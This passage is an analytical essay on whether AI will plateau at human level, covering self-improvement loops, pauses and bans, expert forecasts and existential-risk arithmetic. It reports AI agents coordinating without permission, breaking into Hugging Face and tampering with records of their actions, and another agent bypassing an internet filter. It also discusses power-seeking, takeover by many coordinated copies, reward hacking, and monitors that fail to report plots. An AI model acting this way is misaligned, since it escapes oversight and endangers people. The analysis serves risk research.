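The first factor, *r*, is the return to research, or the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both have roughly tripled each year, so *r* is about 1. The last, *b*, is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch Capabilities Index when algorithmic efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.7. Cunningham and colleagues take it to be 6.5, which agrees with the trend reported earlier, since a tenfold yearly rise in effective compute would then give 15 points a year. The middle factor, *a*, is the increase in research productivity from one more point on the index. With these values of *r* and *b*, it has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them,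 Cunningham and colleagues estimate that *a* has been about 9% since coding agents arrived.

The strength of the loop is then 1 × 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6. That is too weak for the loop to sustain itself, but if the factors stayed constant, it would still multiply the long-run growth produced by extra people and chips by 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

The 9% is a rough figure because it depends on self-reported productivity, which ranges from 1.4 times normal output in one survey to about four times in an Anthropic document. The value of *r* is also uncertain. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If so, research effort may now be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower *r* and raise the threshold. But they see ample evidence that *a* has been rising, and METR's later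 finding that Anthropic's models were improving twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI's use in the research, also suggests a rise.

Chan and colleagues agree that the loop has not yet reached the threshold, and expect newer systems to come close. They are more optimistic about *r*, which studies of three areas of AI research put between 1.2 and 1.9. If AI did all the research, *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half. If *r* were 1, full automation would only keep progress steady. Nobody can yet measure *r* well enough to tell which of these cases is right.

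Other bottlenecks may well slow progress. Researchers test ideas by training models, and if those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, Chan and colleagues think that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. A large training run can take three months or more, however fast the researchers think. In Jones (2025), the speed-up of any field depends on the share of tasks that AI performs, how productive it is at them, and how much the remaining tasks limit overall progress. Thorstad makes the same point about algorithms, which can run no faster than their slowest part allows.

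Limits like these would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call growth spurts. If two parts of training each use half the computing power and AI can improve only one of them, then even eliminating that part's computing needs would make training only twice as efficient, and the spurt would then end. A factor of two is about a third of an order of magnitude, which is small compared with a range of two to eight orders of magnitude.

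Progress could instead accelerate if AI also automates research in the rest of the economy. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a model fitted to trends in AI progress. In the simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the research in other sectors. Better technology makes further research easier, higher output pays for more of it, and growth becomes infinite within six years. Bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation spreads fast enough. But infinite growth is a sign that the model no longer describes the real world. Thorstad warns about such curves with the example of a well-known 1960 model, which fitted past population growth and predicted an infinite human population in 2026. The United Nations now expects the population to level off at about 11 billion.

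Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives about a 50% chance that the software loop alone could keep progress accelerating, 65% for a loop through better chip designs, and 80% for one through building more chips. Trammell and Korinek are cautious about the economy as a whole. In their review, fully automating production transforms growth in every model they consider robust, but automating research alone may not. There are fewer independent opinions than papers, because some papers share authors. Tom Davidson of Forethought and Anton Korinek co-wrote both the simulation paper and the paper by Chan and colleagues. Basil Halperin co-wrote the simulation paper and the one by Cunningham and colleagues.

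The dispute matters less than it seems for whether AI will plateau. Thorstad is right that people who predict growth through many orders of magnitude need extraordinary evidence, but AI can pass the human range without such growth. A self-improvement loop of strength 0.6, or a run of short spurts on top of ordinary progress, would be enough. If self-improvement does take off, it rules out a plateau in AI research, and if it fizzles out, AI progress returns to the pace that people and chips allow.

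The stronger case for a plateau rests on Cunningham and colleagues' distinction between narrow and broad capabilities. The loop requires only that AI gets better at improving algorithms. Skills that matter to the wider economy could lag behind if they depend on data that better algorithms don't supply. AI might then advance quickly in programming and mathematics but stay within the human range at management, nursing or diplomacy for a long time. Cunningham and colleagues add that progress in the narrow skills may eventually spread to the others, and thirty years would give it a long time to do so.

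### A decision to stop

Of the possible causes of a plateau, a deliberate halt is the most closely tied to the human range of ability. People may become alarmed when machines catch up with them, while they can still act on the danger. A ban may come too late once machines are far better than people.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe three obstacles to a ban. Humanity would have to agree that AI threatens its existence. Governments and companies would have to resist great commercial and scientific temptation. They would also have to trust one another, since a developer who stops takes the whole loss while rivals go on creating the risk. These obstacles grow over time, because the more a society relies on AI, the harder it becomes to give up the next version.

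They quote Amodei on the first obstacle, who said in a 2024 interview, "Right now, we don't have an emergency." He was comparing AI with the world wars, when industries accepted losses because everyone saw the emergency.

Accidents could change that, but Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that small accidents, which are likely, change few minds, while one large enough to persuade everybody is unlikely. The accident must also be clearly the fault of an AI system and too hard to prevent next time with a small fix. They also consider whether the world might be persuaded to adopt a ban by argument alone, as it was to end chattel slavery, or whether AI systems might persuade people to stop, perhaps because the systems don't want successors.

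An incident in the summer of 2026 tested the theory. Chan and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to work separately on cybersecurity tests, coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with records of their actions. Nobody could blame a human attacker, but the incident killed no one and seemed fixable with better security.

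The companies responded with pauses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week stop to the training that prepares its latest models for release, and a hold on its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which ended on 28 August. Anthropic, whose models had broken into outside organisations during tests, wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter during training. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI then announced a broader pause for its most capable models, to last until it had more safeguards. Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a new model planned for release in October.

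These pauses barely show in the record of progress. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra six days after it restarted its largest run. METR found that Anthropic's models improved at double speed from August to October, a period that includes the weeks when some of Anthropic's training was paused.

Amodei himself had changed his position by then. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, he called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate its pace, and for cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to bringing in outside evaluators on its own. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed and promised to match that commitment. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat. Amodei's proposals would slow AI progress, but AI would still pass the human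 range. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

Governments did less. President Trump said in September that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors. After his summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China on advanced AI. Axios, in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), reported that the next exchange was due by November. The channel doesn't oblige either country to slow down, but it could help with the third obstacle, because countries need to be able to discuss an accident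 before they can agree on a ban in response.

Events in 2026 considerably weakened the first obstacle but barely changed the other two. They also showed that a pause of weeks is very different from a halt of decades. A company can pause alone, keep its staff and models, and restart when it likes, but a thirty-year halt has to bind every country that can make or buy advanced chips and last through many changes of government.

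A lasting ban would also have to stop progress in chips and algorithms, not just large training runs. At the rates of improvement given earlier for hardware and algorithms, a training run that costs $10 billion today will cost about $3,000 in ten years, and no inspector could find it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne mention monitoring the special chips that AI needs and, more radically, outlawing machine learning or even programming languages.

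Accidents have halted technologies before, which is some encouragement. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne write that nobody in the United States has built a nuclear power station from scratch since the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, though an existing plant in Georgia gained two new reactors in 2023 and 2024. They find these examples only mildly reassuring, since none of these halts has lasted close to a thousand years. A human-level plateau would need to last only thirty years, and by that standard the precedents are more reassuring than they allow. But airships had to compete with aeroplanes, and other countries kept building reactors. No country has banned cars, which kill over a million people a year, or the machines that cause air pollution, which kills millions.

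A ban would also have to come early enough to stop AI near human level. The European Union's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and at the present rate of growth AI might cross the human range in two years if that range is narrow. If a government waits for a disaster before it acts, AI may already be above human level when the ban takes effect.

Rough guesses for each step give a low probability: a 50% chance of a serious AI disaster while systems are in the human range, a 20% chance that it leads to an effective worldwide ban before systems leave that range, and a 25% chance that the ban holds for thirty years. The product is 2.5%. Doubling the last two figures gives 10%. A shorter ban is more likely, and although it wouldn't count as a plateau, it would give people more years to prepare for what comes after it.

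## How a plateau changes estimates of existential risk

Surveys have come closest to asking for the probability of a plateau by asking how soon AI would become far better than people after matching them, but the answers aren't direct estimates of that probability. Even a good estimate wouldn't show how much a plateau would lower existential risk, because AI that stopped at human level might still be dangerous.

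### Forecasts of the step beyond human level

AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. In the first three rounds, it asked some of them to suppose that "high-level machine intelligence" exists, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These respondents then estimated the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would exist within two and thirty years of that point. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first round. The medians come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

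| Round | People surveyed | Chance within two years | Chance within thirty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 10% | 50% |
| 2022 | 738 | 10% | 60% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 10% | 60% |

Each participant saw only some of the questions, and in 2023 just 282 people answered this one.

The median researcher in 2023 therefore gave a 40% chance that thirty years would pass without vastly superhuman machines. This is not the same as a 40% chance of a plateau. The thirty years begin only when machines beat human workers at every task, so the estimate doesn't cover a world where AI stalls at the level of a competent professional. The 40% also includes cases where machines leave the human range but stay clearly, not vastly, better than people. On the other hand, it leaves out some plateaus, because AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as "vastly more capable or vastly cheaper". Machines no better than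 the best people would qualify if they cost a thousandth as much. If the cost of a fixed workload falls fourfold each year, a system stuck at the top of the human range would qualify within five years.

AI Impacts ran the fourth round of its survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) covers the results on dates and dangers, but not the question about vastly better machines. The 1,580 researchers in the analysis gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, five years earlier than in 2023. But they gave the same chance of machines that can do every occupation only by 2098, although the two descriptions mean nearly the same thing. If a change of wording can move an answer by 56 years, the rise from 50% to 60% between 2016 and 2022 doesn't mean much. Only one in ten of those invited replied,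 and the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts draws on.

Forecasters on Metaculus expect a much shorter gap. By February 2025, 233 people had answered *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2020). Their median forecast was 19 months between a "weak" AGI and the first superintelligent oracle, and they put the chance of more than thirty years at 14.6%. A related question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (2021), is about the first superintelligent AI instead. Its median was 30 months in July 2025, with a 12.1% chance of more than fifty years, and 33 months by October.

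These gaps begin much earlier than the ones in the researchers' survey. According to *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021), a single system could meet the site's early bar for AGI by passing a Turing test, scoring 600 on the mathematics part of an American college entrance exam, doing well on a language comprehension test and playing the video game Montezuma's Revenge. A system could do all of this and still be worse than an ordinary adult at most jobs. The 14.6% therefore includes worlds where AI approaches the human range slowly or stops short of it, so it is too high as an estimate of the probability of a plateau. Forecasters also have little reason to estimate such long gaps carefully, because the site plans to settle the two questions in 2300 and 2200.

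The researchers measure the wait from a later starting point than the forecasters and still expect it to be longer, so the two groups disagree by more than the difference between their figures. Part of the disagreement may be about the endpoint, because being vastly better than humans at all professions is a very demanding standard.

Two older polls add little. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after high-level machine intelligence. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports a poll in which the computer scientist Oren Etzioni asked fellows of an American AI association when superintelligence would arrive. A quarter answered "never" and 67.5% chose "more than 25 years". These are shares of respondents, not probabilities,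 and someone who thinks AI will never reach human level would also have answered "never".

### Four layers of safety

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne include a plateau directly in an estimate of risk. Their model has four layers of safety, and humanity survives if any one of them holds. The first two are the technical plateau and the cultural plateau, or ban. If extremely powerful systems appear anyway, their goals may keep them from destroying us (alignment), or people may manage to detect and disable the dangerous ones (oversight). Let *t*, *c*, *a* and *o* be the chances that these layers hold, each on the assumption that the earlier ones have failed. The chance of destruction is then

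$$(1-t)(1-c)(1-a)(1-o)$$

Destruction here covers extinction, a collapse of the population that lasts for thousands of years, and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives. AI that merely held political power would not count. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne work out the result for five imaginary forecasters:

| | Strong optimist | Pessimist | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Cultural plateau fan |
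|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Cultural plateau | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Alignment | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Oversight | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Chance of destruction | 0.01% | 65.6% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's caption describes a product of the chances of success, but the figures are products of the chances of failure, as in the formula.

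The table doesn't show the effect of a technical plateau by itself, because the other layers vary too. The pessimist's risk is 6,561 times the strong optimist's, but the technical plateau accounts for only a factor of nine. The other three layers contribute a factor of nine each. The pessimist and the alignment fan both give a technical plateau a 10% chance, yet the pessimist's risk is three times as high. If the other three layers are each held at a 50% chance of success, raising *t* from 10% to 90% lowers the risk from 11.25% to 1.25%.

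Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne conclude that anyone who thinks the risk is small must be very confident in at least one layer. For example, if there is a 50% chance that at least one of the two plateaus happens, alignment or oversight must succeed in more than 90% of the remaining cases to keep the total risk below 5%.

A technical plateau, as they define it, rules out AI that could destroy humanity, either on its own or in the hands of a terrorist group. Human-level AI might still do so through what they call "supernumerosity", in which companies put millions of human-level systems in charge of much of the economy and of weapons, and the systems come into conflict with people. So a forecaster who gives a human-level plateau a 30% probability should not enter 0.3 in the top row.

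### Risk with and without a plateau

A better calculation gives the plateau a risk of its own. Suppose that AI reaches the human range. Let *p* be the chance that it stays there for thirty years, $r_H$ the existential risk if it does, and $r_S$ the risk if it passes the range sooner. Then

$$\text{risk} = p\,r_H + (1-p)\,r_S = r_S - p\,(r_S - r_H)$$

The second form shows that a plateau matters only to the extent that the two risks differ. The inputs below are all illustrative. The value of 30% for $r_S$ happens to match what the alignment fan's figures imply once both plateaus have failed (0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3).

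| Risk if AI stays at human level ($r_H$) | Total risk if *p* is 5% | Total risk if *p* is 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 28.5% | 21% |
| 10% | 29% | 24% |
| 20% | 29.5% | 27% |
| 30% | 30% | 30% |

With $r_H$ at 10%, making a plateau six times as likely lowers the total risk by only five percentage points, or about a sixth. Even if human-level AI were perfectly safe, the total would fall by only about a quarter. These risk estimates assume that AI reaches the human range. If there is an 80% chance that it does, and AI that stops earlier is harmless, each estimate should be a fifth lower.

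Published estimates of the total risk can't serve as $r_S$, because the people who gave them presumably already allowed for some chance of a plateau. In AI Impacts' fourth survey, researchers put the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power at 18.3% on average, according to Portfolio.hu. The median was 10%. Suppose someone who gives 18.3% also thinks that AI is sure to reach the human range, that a plateau there has a 20% chance, and that $r_H$ is 10%. The plateau then contributes 2 percentage points, and the other 16.3 come from the remaining 80% of cases, so $r_S$ is about 20.4%. Using 18.3% as $r_S$ and then lowering it for a plateau would count the plateau twice.

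### How many copies could run

A plateau removes only one of the reasons to fear that AI might take power. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, list three ways AI could do so: the systems might have far greater abilities than people, there might be a great many of them, or people might hand over power because the systems are useful. The second and third could still happen if AI stops at human level.

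For the second, Bales and colleagues cite Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. He calculated in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level system could use the same amount of computing to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. Training such a system takes far more computation than running it once, so the number of copies is a simple ratio:

$$N = \frac{C}{f \times T}$$

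Here *C* is the number of operations used in training, *f* is the number of operations per second that one copy needs, and *T* is the number of seconds in a year, about 3.15 × 10⁷. If *C* is 10³⁰ and *f* is 10¹⁴, the result is about 320 million copies, nearly a tenth of the number of workers in the world.

The result is very sensitive to *f*. If a copy needed 10¹⁶ operations a second, one of the earlier estimates for the brain, there would be about 3 million copies. Ma and Guo's much higher estimate for the brain would give only about 5,000. But an AI system needn't use as much computation as a brain. And if costs kept falling fourfold each year, the same budget would run a thousand times as many copies after five years.

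If human level is harder to reach than expected, the first developer to reach it may be able to run more copies of its AI. By the scaling rule used earlier, a language model with six times as many parameters needs 36 times as much computation to train, but only about six times as much to run. The developer could therefore run six times as many copies on the computing power used for training.

The danger from a large population of AI systems depends on whether they cooperate. Bales and colleagues say that if they did, their numbers might let them seize power. People rarely manage to conspire on a large scale, because they have different aims and someone reveals the plot. Copies of one system start with the same aims and the same flaws. If each of a million identical copies had a 1% chance of joining a plot, the chance that all of them would join could be close to 1%. For a million people deciding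 independently, it would be practically zero. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that current agents can coordinate without permission. But in Genewein and colleagues' simulated conference, some agents objected to the others' cheating, so similar systems don't always act together.

Other answers in the AI Impacts surveys fit the idea that machines could transform the world without being vastly better than people. In both 2022 and 2023, the median estimate was an 80% chance of technological progress speeding up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within thirty years of high-level machine intelligence. The median chance of machines becoming vastly better than people in the same period was 60%. However, different people answered the two questions in 2023, and most plateaus would fall short of high-level machine intelligence.

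### Carlsmith's premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith makes a case for existential risk that doesn't depend on superintelligence. In his report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, he considers systems with three properties. They make and carry out plans, they understand the world well enough to see what power would do for them, and they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. He then gives a probability for each of six premises, assuming that the earlier ones are true:

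| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| By 2070 it is possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power in ways that do enormous damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
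| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

A system that never outperformed the best person at anything would lack the third property, so the argument does not cover the strictest kind of human-level plateau. But the plateau defined earlier only requires AI to stay within the human range on most tasks, and exceeding that range on a few is enough to meet Carlsmith's condition. AI already outperforms elite debaters at written persuasion, though mainly because it writes more.

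His figures also allow a rough estimate of how far $r_H$ might lie below $r_S$. If such systems already exist, the first premise is true and the probabilities of the remaining premises multiply to 7.9%. A plateau would mainly affect the fifth premise, because systems of roughly human ability would find it harder to turn great damage into permanent control. If this lowers the fifth probability from 40% to 10%, the risk falls to 2%. However, the 10% is a guess, and the argument about numbers is a reason to put it higher.

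The third premise depends much less on how capable the systems are. Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce unwanted goals, and both have occurred in very simple systems. In a boat-racing video game, a system rewarded for points steered in circles to collect them instead of finishing the race. Another system learned to gather shields as protection from monsters and kept gathering them where there were no monsters. A plateau at human level would come long after AI had become capable of such mistakes.

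The standard reason to expect AI to seek power is that money and continued existence help with almost any goal, and this doesn't depend on exceptional ability either. Bales and colleagues give the example of a system whose goal is to prove theorems, which could use money to hire assistants and pay for computers. They also report the engineer Eric Drexler's argument that people can and should build advanced AI without goals of this kind. If companies followed his advice, the standard reason would not apply at any level of ability. But systems that can pursue a goal over many steps are useful, so developers have a reason to build them.

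### What people would have on their side

The main reply is that people would start with far more power than the machines and would face no opponent able to outthink them. People own the land, factories, weapons and power stations, and AI would need human workers to keep its computers running. A superintelligence might overcome these disadvantages in a way nobody had foreseen, but human-level systems would have to rely mostly on the kinds of plans people can understand, and governments have long experience of human conspiracies.

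Bales and colleagues mention a second objection, that systems with abilities like ours might also develop motives like ours. They reply that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without ever questioning their aims. Ordinary human motives are also not very reassuring in a system that can make a million copies of itself.

Oversight should be considerably easier at human level. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that arbitrarily powerful systems require arbitrarily reliable safety measures, and that people can't make anything that reliable. If AI stops improving, the required reliability stops rising, and engineers have time to catch up. They can also put a system in the same situation thousands of times to see what it does, which is impossible with a person. And they can use AI to monitor AI. If a monitor has only a 5% chance of noticing each step of a hundred-step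 plot, the plot has about a 0.6% chance of going undetected.

That calculation assumes that the monitor would report a plot it noticed and that each step gives it a fresh chance to notice. A monitor that is a copy of the plotters may not report the plot, and if it misses one step, it may miss the others for the same reason. Oversight also gets harder as the number of systems grows. If a million systems each make a thousand important decisions a day, an error rate of one in a billion produces one serious error a day. People could reduce both problems by using monitors from different developers and keeping AI away from the most dangerous decisions.

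During a plateau, power could shift from people to AI without any plot if companies and governments hand over work because machines do it more cheaply. Bales and colleagues mention that armed forces might give AI control of drones. After thirty years, AI might run most factories, fleets and ministries, and robots might do the maintenance that AI once needed people for. People would have a large advantage at the start of the plateau, but it could shrink every year even if AI became no more intelligent.

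People could also use human-level AI against each other. A system as good as an expert biologist would be a valuable adviser to a terrorist group, and a plateau would give such groups decades to get hold of one. Defenders would have the same systems and usually more computing power, but they would have to prevent every attack.

These arguments support an $r_H$ well below $r_S$ but clearly above zero. The worked example's ratio of one to three is a reasonable guess for a plateau at which AI can do a wide range of jobs. That ratio would be too low if the few tasks at which AI surpassed people included designing weapons or breaking into computers. It would be too high if AI were near the level of the median adult and could do little skilled work.

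### When a plateau ends

So far the formula treats a plateau as the end of the story, but a thirty-year plateau may be followed by superintelligence in the thirty-first year. Let *e* be the chance that AI eventually passes the human range after a plateau, and $r_L$ the risk from that later step. Over the long run, the risk on the plateau branch is

$$r_H + (1 - r_H)\,e\,r_L$$

If $r_H$ is 10%, the plateau is certain to end, and the later step is as dangerous as it would have been without a delay, this comes to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3, or 37%. That is higher than the 30% without a plateau, because humanity faces one danger and then the other. The comparison slightly overstates the difference, since the 30% already includes the danger from human-level systems while AI crosses the range quickly. Still, with these figures, a plateau lowers long-run risk only if the delay cuts $r_L$ below about 22%.

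With a 30% chance of a plateau, the total risk would be 24% if the plateau never ended. If it ended, the total risk would be 26.7% if thirty years of preparation had cut $r_L$ to 10%, and 32.1% if the preparation had achieved nothing.

A thirty-year plateau would give safety researchers a long time to study systems about as capable as people, with help from those systems, and laws could catch up with the technology. The delay would also have value for everyone who gets to live through it. But Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne note that sophisticated AI might protect humanity from other threats, so a delay could leave people exposed to those threats for longer.

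How useful the time a plateau provides is depends partly on what stopped progress. If a ban covers large training runs but not chip-making, and hardware gets 1.5 times better each year, the same money will buy about 190,000 times as much computing after thirty years. Once the ban ended, AI might cross the rest of the human range in a single training run, and people would have little chance to react. A plateau caused by a lack of chips wouldn't lead to such a jump. But a technical plateau can happen without anyone agreeing about the danger, so companies might spend the whole thirty years racing to end it.

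A delay lowers risk estimates that have a deadline, even if it only postpones the danger. Carlsmith's estimate runs to 2070. If AI reached the human range in 2035 and stayed there until 2065, an estimate to 2070 would leave out nearly all of the danger from superintelligence. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers about the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power within the next hundred years, and asked others about the same outcome with no time limit. The mean answers were 14.4% and 16.2%, and both medians were 5%. The researchers apparently expected most of the danger to come within a century, which is long enough to include the end of a thirty-year plateau.

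A much longer plateau isn't automatically safe either. A risk of 10% over thirty years is about 0.35% a year, which would reach a total of 65% after three hundred years. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about surviving powerful AI by luck, since people would have to be lucky repeatedly. The yearly risk would probably fall as people learned to live with the systems, but a permanent ceiling at human level would be safe only if that risk fell close to zero.

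### Why the inputs depend on each other

Some facts about the world affect both *p* and $r_S$, so choosing *p* only from evidence about progress and $r_S$ only from evidence about safety can miss how they are related. For example, slow progress makes a plateau more likely and also gives people more time to prepare if AI passes the range anyway.

Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely. If progress is fast, *p* is 5% and $r_S$ is 40%. If it is slow, *p* is 50% and $r_S$ is 15%. With $r_H$ at 10% in both cases, the risk is 38.5% if progress is fast and 12.5% if it is slow, so the overall risk is 25.5%. Someone who averaged *p* and $r_S$ separately would use 27.5% for each and get 22.7%. This is too low because AI is more likely to pass the human range in the case where passing it is more dangerous.

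The same link affects how a forecaster should respond to news. If it became clear that progress was slow, the estimated risk would fall by 13 points, from 25.5% to 12.5%. A forecaster who raised *p* to 50% but left $r_S$ at its average would lower the estimate by only 4 points, from 22.7% to 18.8%.

Other evidence raises both *p* and $r_S$, which partly offset each other in the total risk. A series of frightening accidents would make a ban more likely, but it would also suggest that AI is harder to control than people had thought. If *p* rose from 5% to 15% and $r_S$ from 30% to 40%, the total risk would rise from 29% to 35.5% despite the greater chance of a plateau. The evaluation problem also raises both. If people can't judge work beyond their own level, training may stall near that level, but if AI gets past it anyway, people will be bad at noticing that something has gone wrong.

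Even $r_H$ isn't independent of *p*. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system that could destroy a small city, and a safety technology that prevents it from doing so. Because no disaster happens, nobody stops the research, and a later system gets around the technology and destroys humanity. They conclude that work to prevent accidents has a hidden drawback, and suggest that some safety researchers should prepare to use an accident or a near miss to push for a ban.

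The effect is real but probably small. Suppose safety work halves $r_H$ from 10% to 5%, and the resulting lack of accidents halves *p* from 10% to 5%. With $r_S$ at 30%, the total risk rises from 28% to 28.75%. If the same work also lowers $r_S$ by one point, to 29%, the total falls to 27.8%, slightly below the original 28%. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne accept that preventing any one accident may hardly change the chance of a ban, but certainly prevents the harm the accident would have done.
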